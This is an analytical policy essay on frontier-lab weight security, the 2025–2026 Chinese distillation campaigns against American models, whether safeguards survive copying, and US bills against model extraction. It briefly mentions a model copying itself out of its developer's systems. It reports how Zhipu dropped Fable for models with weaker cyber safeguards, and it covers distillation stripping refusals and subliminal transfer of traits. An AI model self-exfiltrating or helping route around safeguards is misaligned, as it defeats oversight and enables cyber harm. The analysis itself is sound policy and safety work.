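Weight security probably has more support among safety researchers than any other protection against copying. No survey appears to have measured this, so the judgement is based on who argues for it. Toner writes that people broadly consider weights the most important intellectual property for a frontier lab to protect. The experts RAND thanks include the safety researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, although RAND notes that not all of its advisers support every recommendation.

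People with different views also reach this position. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in Situational Awareness by a former OpenAI researcher, starts from rivalry with China and argues that American investment in AI will be wasted if others can steal the weights or the key methods. In an essay for War on the Rocks (2025), a long-standing critic of government secrecy argues that transparency alone cannot deal with malicious actors or Chinese espionage.

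One reason for the agreement is that weight security takes little away from anyone else. Customers can use the model as before, researchers can publish safety techniques, and a lab can let outside evaluators test a model without giving them a copy. A developer that wants to release its weights can still do so. The prize effect should be small too, since labs already expect to keep their weights and plan their investments accordingly. Weight security also has a benefit unrelated to rivals. One route to catastrophe that Anthropic assesses is a model copying itself out of the company's systems and operating on its own. Limiting how fast data can leave those systems would make this harder, as well as theft.

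A lab's interest in protecting its returns does not lead it to buy enough of this security. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, one of RAND's authors, explains that a company bears only a fraction of the harm a compromised AI system could do. If a foreign state planted a hidden weakness for use in a future war, for example, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while the benefit goes mostly to society. Commercial interest may lead a lab to buy enough security to keep out criminals and competitors, but it gives the lab much less reason to pay for defences against states.

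### Cost and slower research

At SL1 and SL2, labs mostly have to do thoroughly what careful companies already do. SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience. At SL5, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in a product customers were using. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt a lab's productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

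RAND proposes letting researchers work with a model through software that prevents them from copying its weights. Most work does not require unrestricted access to the full weights. But strict controls could slow safety research that examines a model's internal workings.

Guarding methods as closely as weights would burden a lab far more. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the RAND approach to research know-how, which a person can pass on in a short conversation. Their main remedy is to divide a lab into compartments so that few people know a complete method. At the top two security levels, a lab might also need isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Compartments would hinder safety researchers who need to understand how the whole system works, and would make their findings harder to share. The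 objection that security slows research is therefore much stronger against keeping methods secret than against securing weights.

Nevo argues that a lab which spends heavily on security while its rivals do not puts itself at a disadvantage, so competition discourages this precaution, as it does the others in the race models. If all labs spent as heavily, however, the slower research might not reduce safety. In Gan's model of the race, most of the danger came from labs moving faster than they would have if they had set their pace together.

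### Vetting foreign staff

Ding was a Chinese national and an insider, and a lab might respond to cases like his by hiring fewer foreigners. That would be a serious loss, because American labs recruit many of their researchers from abroad. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that risk-based vetting would let labs protect national security and still hire the world's best researchers.

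Protecting model weights gives a lab little reason, on its own, to turn foreign researchers away. If only a few dozen employees can access the weights, the lab can vet them closely without scrutinizing everyone else as closely. Keeping its methods from foreign intelligence services is a broader problem that involves nearly every researcher, since each of them knows part of the methods.

### Closer ties with the state, and who holds the lead

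*AI Security Priorities* argues that labs cannot reach SL5 without the government, because SL5 requires isolated facilities at secure locations and powers that no company has. A government that guards a lab's weights could more easily control what the lab does with them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that a confrontation in early 2026 between the US Department of War and Anthropic, over military use of AI, drew public attention to the question of when a government would take over a lab. The government also has considerable power over labs whose weights it does not guard. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes 18 days in June when the US government's actions made two of the country's most capable models unavailable worldwide. Helping labs secure their weights would add to the government's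 power over them, but labs that refused the help would still be subject to the power it already has.

A harder objection is that security protects whoever is ahead, whatever their intentions. Anthropic warns that AI able to automate research could "disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations", even if it stayed under human control. The War on the Rocks essay warns that China could gain a monopoly on global power by developing such AI first. The same concern applies to an American company or government that kept such a system to itself, and there is little evidence that those ahead use their lead to be more careful.

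Still, weak security would be a poor way to spread power. The weights would go to whoever is best at stealing them, mostly intelligence agencies and criminals, and the public would get nothing. A lab or government that thought power was too concentrated could test a model and then release it deliberately. AI Frontiers proposes pairing stronger protection of unreleased models with more transparency about them. This seems the better answer, because outsiders would then know what a developer with a well-protected lead can do.

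### What a government could contribute

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published in the online journal Just Security in late November, argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The administration had already moved partly in this direction. In a June memo, the president told agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries and to work more closely with AI companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

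The gap between a lab's losses and everyone else's supports Feldman and colleagues' starting premise. If the public bears most of the harm from a theft, a private company will tend to spend too little on preventing it. But this does not settle what the government should do, and some of the measures other authors have proposed withstand the objections much better than others.

Sharing expertise would create the least dependence. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop better ways to check software for weaknesses and share these methods with AI companies, some of which have codebases of up to billions of lines. ARI, an advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure and improve the sharing of threat information. Such help would lower the cost of security and give officials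 little new say over what labs build, but it would not make a lab accept the slower research that SL4 and SL5 require.

Binding security rules could do that. If they applied to every American frontier lab, no lab would lose ground to another American lab by being careful, though all of them might lose some to foreign rivals. In a separate study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, RAND found that such rules work only with a capable institution behind them, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Such a system would take time to build, but the labs would remain private and could decide how to run their research.

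Government money and secure sites would help labs most in reaching the highest security levels, but would also make them most dependent on the government. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that the government share the costs, guarantee purchases or provide common infrastructure. A lab whose weights sit in a government facility, and whose largest customer is the government, would find it hard to refuse a military request. Security at these levels could also exclude foreign staff. RAND's SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top secret material, and American security clearances normally go only to citizens. If officials required clearances for everyone at a lab, they would exclude many of its researchers, which Khawam and Schnabel hope to avoid. Officials could limit the damage by requiring clearances only for the few people who can reach the weights.

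None of these measures would by itself make whoever holds a secured lead more careful. The government could make its help conditional, for instance by requiring a lab to let independent evaluators examine its unreleased models. But the government would then have to accept scrutiny of systems it may want for its own military. Of the three objections that involve the state, better security engineering can do the least about this one.

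## The distillation campaigns of 2025 and 2026, and what copying carries over

A lab that secures its weights can still lose part of its research, because rivals can train on the answers it sells. In 2026, American labs and the US government accused most of China's leading AI developers of doing this on a very large scale. Those who want to stop it for safety reasons argue that it gives followers dangerous capabilities sooner and that the copies lack the original's safeguards. There is good evidence that the copying happened, but much less on how much it speeds up followers or what happens to the safeguards.

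### What the labs and the government reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of running more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

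Anthropic identified the developers mainly from IP addresses and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

OpenAI and Google made similar accusations the same month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically and hidden where their requests came from. Google reported that such attempts against its Gemini models had increased over the previous year.

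The accusations grew through the spring and summer. In April a White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had seen. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) says this campaign ran between 22 April and 5 June.

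On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model with near-frontier performance. Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios described an internal Moonshot platform for switching between routes to American models, but that he gave no details of how the government knew.

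On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies repeated the charge about Fable, one of 18 American models they said Moonshot had distilled. They also said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this is an inference, and that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

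The same month, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
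| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | – | No count (bought transcripts from resellers) |

The June accusation against Alibaba, for 28.8 million exchanges, overlaps with the later count.

These numbers cover different uses of Claude. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and trained its Qwen models on the results. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as the work of their own models, and kept copies for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, apparently without its customers' knowledge. One of those customers, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with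 the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance data on a single person.

Anthropic's claims about Zhipu matter most for safety. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu's researchers reportedly turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and collected solutions from another American lab's best model. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. They had tried Fable first, but its safeguards against cyberattacks degraded the results, so they switched to the other two models, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. If this account is right, Zhipu set out to copy hacking skills rather than picking them up while copying ordinary programming. Those skills are also useful for defence, so we can't tell from this account what Zhipu wanted them for.

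Anthropic's September account gives less support to the charge over Kimi K3. It mentions one distillation case involving Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and the only attempts on Fable it describes are Zhipu's. The Moonshot requests it describes went mostly to Opus, a less capable line. Moonshot may still have distilled Fable, but there is little public evidence that it did.

### What the accused said

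The companies have said very little. None of the three had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* covered the February accusations. Moonshot did not answer Johnson about Kimi K3, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* noted that none of the six firms in the September warning responded to requests for comment. Alibaba did not reply even to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

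The Chinese government has said more. A few days after the Kimi K3 accusation, its commerce ministry said the American charges had no factual basis and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures, according to DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制*. In September an embassy spokesman called the agencies' warning a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

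The complaint about double standards has some merit. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. But many Chinese models are open-weight, and where the licence permits it, anyone may train on their outputs without false accounts or stolen payment cards. The complaint also doesn't explain the traffic that Anthropic recorded.

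Anthropic would benefit if governments acted against its competitors, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. Still, three labs have reported the same kind of activity in some detail. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, but thinks there is strong evidence that they practise it. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) also found descriptions of the practice, including adversarial distillation, in Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. How much distillation helps these developers is more worth debating than whether they use it.

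### How much a follower gains

The American agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop AI. Toner had told the Senate in April that several other factors were at least as important, including the real inventiveness of Chinese researchers, hacking, and insiders who take secrets with them. According to SecureWorld's account of the warning, the agencies' evidence concerns which models the companies used, for which skills and by what route. That evidence establishes a large and organised effort, but not how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it.

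Sokhansanj pointed out that Anthropic's February account attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, far fewer than to Moonshot or MiniMax. Yet DeepSeek's models were among the best in China. Those exchanges might be no more than the ordinary distillation Musk described, in which case copying Claude can hardly explain DeepSeek's success.

This argument has weakened since Sokhansanj made it in July. The figure covers only Claude, and DeepSeek had other models to learn from. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek take large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024, before the release of R1. In September, Anthropic counted 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks, about eighty times the February total. Sokhansanj also wrote that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning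 traces, but Anthropic has since reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot obtained some. His point about Claude still holds for the origins of DeepSeek's success, because what DeepSeek did in July 2026 cannot explain the models that made it famous in early 2025.

The agencies said that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of its V3 and R1 models, but four of the American models they listed came out too late for the original versions. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or Grok 4 came out. Those four can only have contributed to later versions. Some of the GPT-4 variants on the list were available in time.

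Moonshot's Kimi K3 was already on the market when Johnson described Fable as recently released, so any help from Fable probably came near the end of training, after Moonshot had done most of the work of building the 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training its models on advanced American servers, possibly accessed through Thailand. If true, that would also help explain the models' strength.

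#### What experiments have measured

Distillation can transfer a great deal under good conditions. In the Epoch AI results described earlier, a fairly small student of DeepSeek-R1 came within about seven points of its teacher on a hard mathematics competition. However, DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had full access to the reasoning traces. In July 2026 the company CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, to improve the financial reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model from OpenAI. The student improved in that field, according to the security firm Penligent.

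Anthropic writes that its own research found "significant uplift" in reasoning, coding and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with software tools), from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It does not say how large the gain was, which model it trained or how good that model already was. Qwen or Kimi may gain less from Claude than a weaker model would, since they start closer to the frontier. Sokhansanj also raises this possibility and wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to study it.

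Training on another model's answers can even make a student model worse. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, Qwen models lost performance after training on answers from a small Llama model. Much of the performance came back when the experimenters started the student's answer with some text from the original Qwen model. The student seems to have kept its abilities but picked up a style of reasoning that suited it badly. Because the teacher was small, these results are limited evidence of how much a developer could learn from Claude. But they suggest that transcripts are of little use until somebody works out how to train on them, which may be why Zhipu and Xiaomi put so much effort into cleaning theirs.

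A student model can gain dangerous skills from harmless answers. Four open-weight models became better at chemical weapons tasks after training on seemingly innocent chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about a thousand examples were enough to make a difference. Neither chemistry textbooks nor answers from an open-weight model gave the same consistent improvement. Stronger teachers produced larger gains, and answers about chemistry helped much more than answers about general science or engineering. This last result seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that distillation can help a model towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the transcripts contain little about those subjects. They could both be true if general reasoning helps a little in every subject and related material helps a lot, but Anthropic would need to publish its figures for anyone to tell.

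#### What the effort tells us

Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million tokens of output. Anthropic does not give the average length of an answer, but at the list price the output of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $3.8 million if answers averaged 1,000 tokens, and about $19 million if they averaged 5,000. Resellers charge a fraction of the list price. A frontier training run costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so distillation would be a sensible purchase for Alibaba even if it improved the finished model only modestly.

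The copied text is also a small part of what goes into a model. The agencies speak of billions of tokens, while a frontier model's training data runs to trillions of words, so a follower still has to supply the rest of the data and the computing power. The copied text affects the model more than its size suggests, because it comes late in training and teaches the skills that are most expensive to develop independently. The Frontier Model Forum says the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier can get and how much computing power it has for training.

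Just Security cites estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023, even though the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14%. Some people think distillation explains why the gap is so small. It could account for part of it, but so could smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad, which the same article discusses at length. Its author wants sanctions on the Chinese labs but concedes that the gain from any particular campaign is hard to measure from outside.

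Distillation probably saves followers real time and money on reasoning, coding and agentic work, but it is probably not the main reason they keep up. Nobody outside the companies can say whether it saves them one month or six. A follower that relies on imitation alone also stays behind, because it can't learn from a model until that model goes on sale. Anthropic reports no attempts on Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Distillation therefore reduces a lab's lead after release but has little effect on the lead it holds with models it keeps to itself.

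### Whether safeguards survive

In February Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September it was saying more firmly that the safeguards "do not transfer". That is true of filters and account monitoring, which are not part of the model. It is less clearly true of trained refusals, because a student model could learn to refuse from the teacher's answers.

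Answers to ordinary programming tasks contain few refusals, and the developer will discard those as failed answers. But programming skill is general, so a model that has learned to find and repair software flaws is better able to exploit them.

However, the student starts as an existing model, which may or may not already refuse harmful requests. To find out how distillation changes this, an experimenter would give the same harmful requests to the teacher, the starting model and the finished student, and count how often each complies. The figures below are invented examples of three possible results.

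| What happens in training | Teacher complies | Starting model complies | Student complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student learns the teacher's refusals | 2% | 40% | 5% |
| The student learns no refusals | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| The student loses refusals it already had | 2% | 5% | 40% |

The distilled models in the last two rows could both be described as lacking safeguards, but for different reasons. In one, distillation made the student more capable but removed no safeguards, so it helps with harmful requests as readily as before. In the other, distillation removed fairly good safeguards that the student already had.

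Neither of Anthropic's accounts includes a comparison of this kind, nor does the Frontier Model Forum's brief on distillation. Just Security refers to academic and industry research suggesting that adversarial distillation can erode a model's safety training, which would correspond to the last row. That is plausible, since even modest further training can remove refusals when that is its aim. But showing that it happened to Qwen or Kimi would require the starting models, which the public does not always have.

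#### When hidden traits pass to a student

A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up traits that those outputs don't appear to contain. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues, in work published by Anthropic, called this subliminal learning. They had a model that preferred owls to other animals write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on the numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could spread the same way, through data that looked harmless.

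The effect occurred only when teacher and student had the same base model, meaning that they were the same model before later training made them differ. Because two such models start with the same weights, a small training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to move its weights in the teacher's direction. The liking for owls is passed on because it depends on the same weights. In a student with a different base, training on those numbers changes the weights in some other way, and the liking for owls is not passed on. The effect therefore gives little reason to expect that a follower who copied Claude's programming ability into a different base model would also get Claude's caution.

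Claude and Kimi come from different developers and do not share a base model, so there is no reason to expect Claude's dispositions, whether good habits or undetected flaws, to reach Kimi by this hidden route. The route matters more inside one company, for example when a developer trains a new version of a model on an older version's outputs.

Traits that show in the text, by contrast, can pass between any two models. If a copier's transcripts include Claude declining a request or reasoning about whether to help, the student model can learn some caution from them through ordinary training. Alibaba and others collected enormous numbers of reasoning traces. It is unknown whether those traces included any such caution, or whether the developers filtered it out.

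#### Safeguards on the teacher

Safeguards on a model can also limit what a copy learns from it. In Anthropic's account, Zhipu could not extract good hacking solutions from Fable and gave up on it. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but it makes sense that a student model cannot learn from answers the teacher model never gives.

The protection was limited because Zhipu found two other models it could use instead. If every frontier lab had guarded hacking skills as closely as Anthropic says it did with Fable, Zhipu would have had only older or open-weight models to turn to. Even then, some of the skill would leak through harmless answers. In the chemistry experiments, training on harmless answers raised dangerous capabilities, though by less than training on harmful ones. A lab that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent still can't reasonably refuse every question about chemistry.

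### How far the follower is responsible

A developer that distils a model can still add safeguards afterwards. It can use its own examples to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and if it sells access, it can run filters and monitor accounts as the American labs do. It could also distil Claude's refusals by sending it harmful requests and training on the answers, although it would quickly lose accounts that way.

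Followers already train their models to avoid certain subjects when they have a reason to. According to Anthropic's February account, DeepSeek had Claude write versions of politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or Communist Party leaders, that would pass the censors. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably used them to train its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects. A company that can do that can also train a model not to help with biological weapons. Only tests of followers' released models can show whether they have done so.

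This is only partly a matter of choice. A developer that copies a capability may not have studied its dangers, and may lack the tests and staff that the original developer built up along the way. It can buy the capability from a reseller in a few weeks, but understanding it takes longer. A follower that releases its model's weights also can no longer enforce its safeguards, but that problem comes from the decision to release them and would arise even if the follower had built the model entirely through its own research.

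Anthropic's claim is therefore right about filters and monitoring. It is probably also right about refusals when the copied material is mostly programming and mathematics, though the labs have not published the comparison that would show this. The evidence does not show that distillation by itself makes a model unsafe. Alibaba could build a safe model using Claude's answers, or an unsafe one without them.

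For the same reason, blocking distillation would not make a careless developer more careful. It would delay or weaken that developer's next model, and the safety gained depends on by how much, which nobody knows. A delay could still be valuable if others used the time, for instance to fix software flaws that the model might find. Getting followers to test their models and train them to refuse harmful requests would help regardless of how the models acquired their capabilities, at least until the developers released the weights.

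## Proposed laws against distillation

The safety case for a law against distillation depends on how much it would delay copying and how much it would burden people who pose little danger. Lawmakers could punish fraudulent access, which is the use of false accounts and disguised locations to reach a model. Or they could give labs a property right in what their models write, which would make it illegal to train on an answer without permission, even if it was obtained honestly. The bills before Congress in 2026 mostly concern foreign copiers and fraudulent access, but the main one has a clause that comes close to a property right.

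### Why existing law protects outputs weakly

Copyright protects the code a lab writes, but distillation copies the model's answers. A lab has no copyright in answers its model wrote unaided, and if a human contributed enough to count as an author, that person is more likely to be the customer than someone at the lab. Patents are no better suited to stopping distillation. As Sokhansanj notes, the labs have not claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

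Trade secrets are a closer call. A single answer is not secret, but a lab could argue that millions of answers together reveal something that is. In the nearest precedent, *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade secret claim go ahead over the mass collection of life insurance quotes from a website. The plaintiff alleged that a competitor had gathered enough of its database to threaten the plaintiff's business. Sokhansanj thinks the ruling does not extend to distillation, because the case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. The database matters because someone who collects enough of its stored quotes has copied it, whereas a model generates its answers on request, and no number of them adds up to its weights.

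A lab has a better argument for a trade secret claim when copiers obtain something the lab never meant to show them, such as a model's full hidden reasoning. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had obtained some of this reasoning, so a claim against them looks more plausible by Sokhansanj's own standard, though it is still untested.

Contracts are the labs' most direct protection. A lab can sue a customer who breaks its terms of service or close their account. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't bind a developer that buys transcripts from a reseller, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. An American lab would also struggle to enforce its terms against a developer in China that signed up under false names, even though that developer agreed to them.

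The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, carries criminal penalties, but breaking a company's terms of service is generally not enough to violate it. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), after a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database he had permission to use. The Court held that the Act depends on whether someone was entitled to reach the information, not on why they wanted it. A customer who pays for Claude and then trains on its answers is in much the same position as the officer.

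In *United States v. Cuomo*, however, a different appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials to extract protected records from a public state website. Sokhansanj infers that a developer could break the law by returning under a false identity after a lab cut off its access. A lab that wants this protection should therefore ban the accounts it catches. Prosecutors would still have to get custody of the defendants, and the people behind the largest campaigns are in China.

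### What the Model Theft Act would do

The most developed proposal is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in April. Under the bill, the government would identify foreign copiers, name them publicly and decide whether to penalise them, but labs would not gain a new right to sue.

Much depends on what counts as a "model extraction attack". The bill defines this as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model, where the querying does at least one of these things:

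- gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- breaks terms of service that specifically prohibit using outputs to train or improve another model

The last condition requires no deception. Under the bill, a customer that trains a model in violation of the provider's terms has carried out an attack, even if it signed up under its own name and paid the full price. The bill sets no minimum scale and doesn't require the copied capability to be dangerous. Officials may infer the copier's purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of its requests or their concentration on particular skills.

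The penalties apply only to foreign persons. The bill names China and Russia as countries of concern, but it also covers foreign persons elsewhere who attempt or carry out such an attack, so a company in Paris or a university in Toronto could face penalties. The bill protects only closed models with American owners, so it does not cover training on an open-weight model or copying a French lab's model. It does cover foreign resellers who knowingly supply accounts that let copiers evade a lab's location limits, but it exempts services that only help people in countries such as China reach the internet for free expression.

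Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to assess who has carried out attacks and who runs the account networks. It would also have to publish an AI Model Extraction Attackers List of those it found to have conducted or directed attacks in the past year. The bill sets no standard of proof for the list and no procedure for challenging an entry. Officials could not publish a lab's confidential evidence without the lab's permission, so a listed company might never see the evidence against it.

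A committee of officials would also have to vote on whether to add copiers to the Entity List. IAPS notes that the government presumes it will refuse licences to supply anyone on the list. The committee must vote within 210 days of enactment, but only on attacks that take place after the assessment is complete. If officials took the full 180 days over the assessment, the vote would cover only thirty days of conduct. The bill would require a vote on a company that ran campaigns in 2025 and 2026 only if it carried on after the assessment. The bill mainly adds a deadline, because the committee can already list a company when it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests.

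The sanctions clause, which also covers past campaigns, would allow but not require the president to freeze the American assets of any copier or reseller that the assessment identifies, and to bar Americans from dealing with them. In its cost estimate for *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to require about five extra full-time staff and $35 million through 2031. It expected very few additional people or organisations to face penalties.

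The bill protects legitimate research mainly by excluding training that complies with the model owner's terms or has the owner's permission. It also mentions a "permitted exception" but does not define one. In practice, the owner would decide which research is legitimate. An owner that allows academic distillation this year could forbid it next year by changing its terms, and the same experiment would then meet the federal definition of an attack.

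The assessment must cover the economic and national security consequences of successful attacks, so it could supply some of the missing evidence on how much distillation helps followers. But the bill does not specifically require the assessment to examine whether copied models keep their safeguards, and none of the bill's penalties depends on how dangerous the resulting model is. Zhipu, which Anthropic accuses of trying to copy hacking skills, would be in the same legal position as a foreign company that copied Claude's ability to format spreadsheets.

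### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. In mid-November, Hansen was urging Congress to pass the bill. It had not become law by early December, when the bill tracker The Lobby still listed the full House vote as pending.

Its supporters had also tried to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act, which members of Congress use to carry bills that might not get a vote of their own. In June, Huizenga proposed adding the whole Model Theft Act to the House's defence bill as a new Division E, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). This version moved the assessment and the public list from the State Department to the Commerce Department but kept the definition of an attack. The same month, the advocacy group FDD Action organised a letter in support,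 the *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), which called for penalties that make such attacks "cost more than they yield".

The attempt seems to have gone badly. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, listed three AI chip bills that senators planned to include in their version of the defence bill, but the Model Theft Act was not among them. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A later text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has nine divisions, including a State Department authorisation (Division E). None is named after the Model Theft Act, but a shorter version of the Act could still be a section within one of them.

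The White House had set out its own position in April in NSTM-4, a memorandum from its science and technology office. It treated foreign distillation campaigns as a national security threat, but a memorandum cannot create new crimes. Kratsios, who heads the office, also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The White House suggested helping labs and the government share information about copiers, which requires no new rights over model outputs.

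In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. According to Johnson, it would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers. Whitesides argued for the bill on safety grounds, saying that every month the lead is protected is a month in which to build safeguards. Voluntary guidance would probably help smaller companies that sell access to models more than Anthropic or OpenAI, which already know a lot about the problem. It would do little harm to researchers, because nobody could face sanctions for ignoring it.

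Defence bills can also address copying by restricting what the government buys. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) notes that the 2026 defence act bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's, from government use. A contractor could evade a ban on a named product by altering and renaming the model, which is the reason for covering derivative models in the 2027 act as well. Deciding what counts as a derivative is difficult. A model that starts from DeepSeek's weights could inherit a hidden flaw, but a model with a different base that has only trained on DeepSeek's answers is much less likely to. A broad definition would exclude the version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that CTGT improved with a DeepSeek model's help, with little gain in security. However derivatives are defined, such a clause protects the government from foreign models but does not stop anyone from copying American ones,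 though it might make the copies harder to sell.

### What a property right would add

Neither the Model Theft Act nor the October bill would make outputs a lab's property. IAPS comes closer by suggesting that the government consider using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Under that law, the president must identify foreigners who knowingly took part in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets that seriously threatens national security or the economy. The president must then impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on them. The government made its first designations under the law in February 2026. Using it against the three companies would require officials to treat capabilities gathered through a model's answers as a trade secret, which IAPS concedes would be a "novel interpretation".

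Sokhansanj worries that if the government treated training on another model's answers as trade secret theft in its foreign policy, American labs could make the same argument in court against American competitors.

There is a serious argument for going further than banning fraudulent access, because rules about access do not cover a developer that buys transcripts from someone else, and the seller may be out of reach. A property right in the transcripts would apply to whoever trained on them. Depending on how Congress wrote it, a lab might also be able to sue an American cloud company that offered the resulting model, but the lab would have to prove where the training data came from. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, as Fedasiuk (2026) reports in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. If such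 traces are reliable enough for a court, a property right could reduce what a copier earns in the United States.

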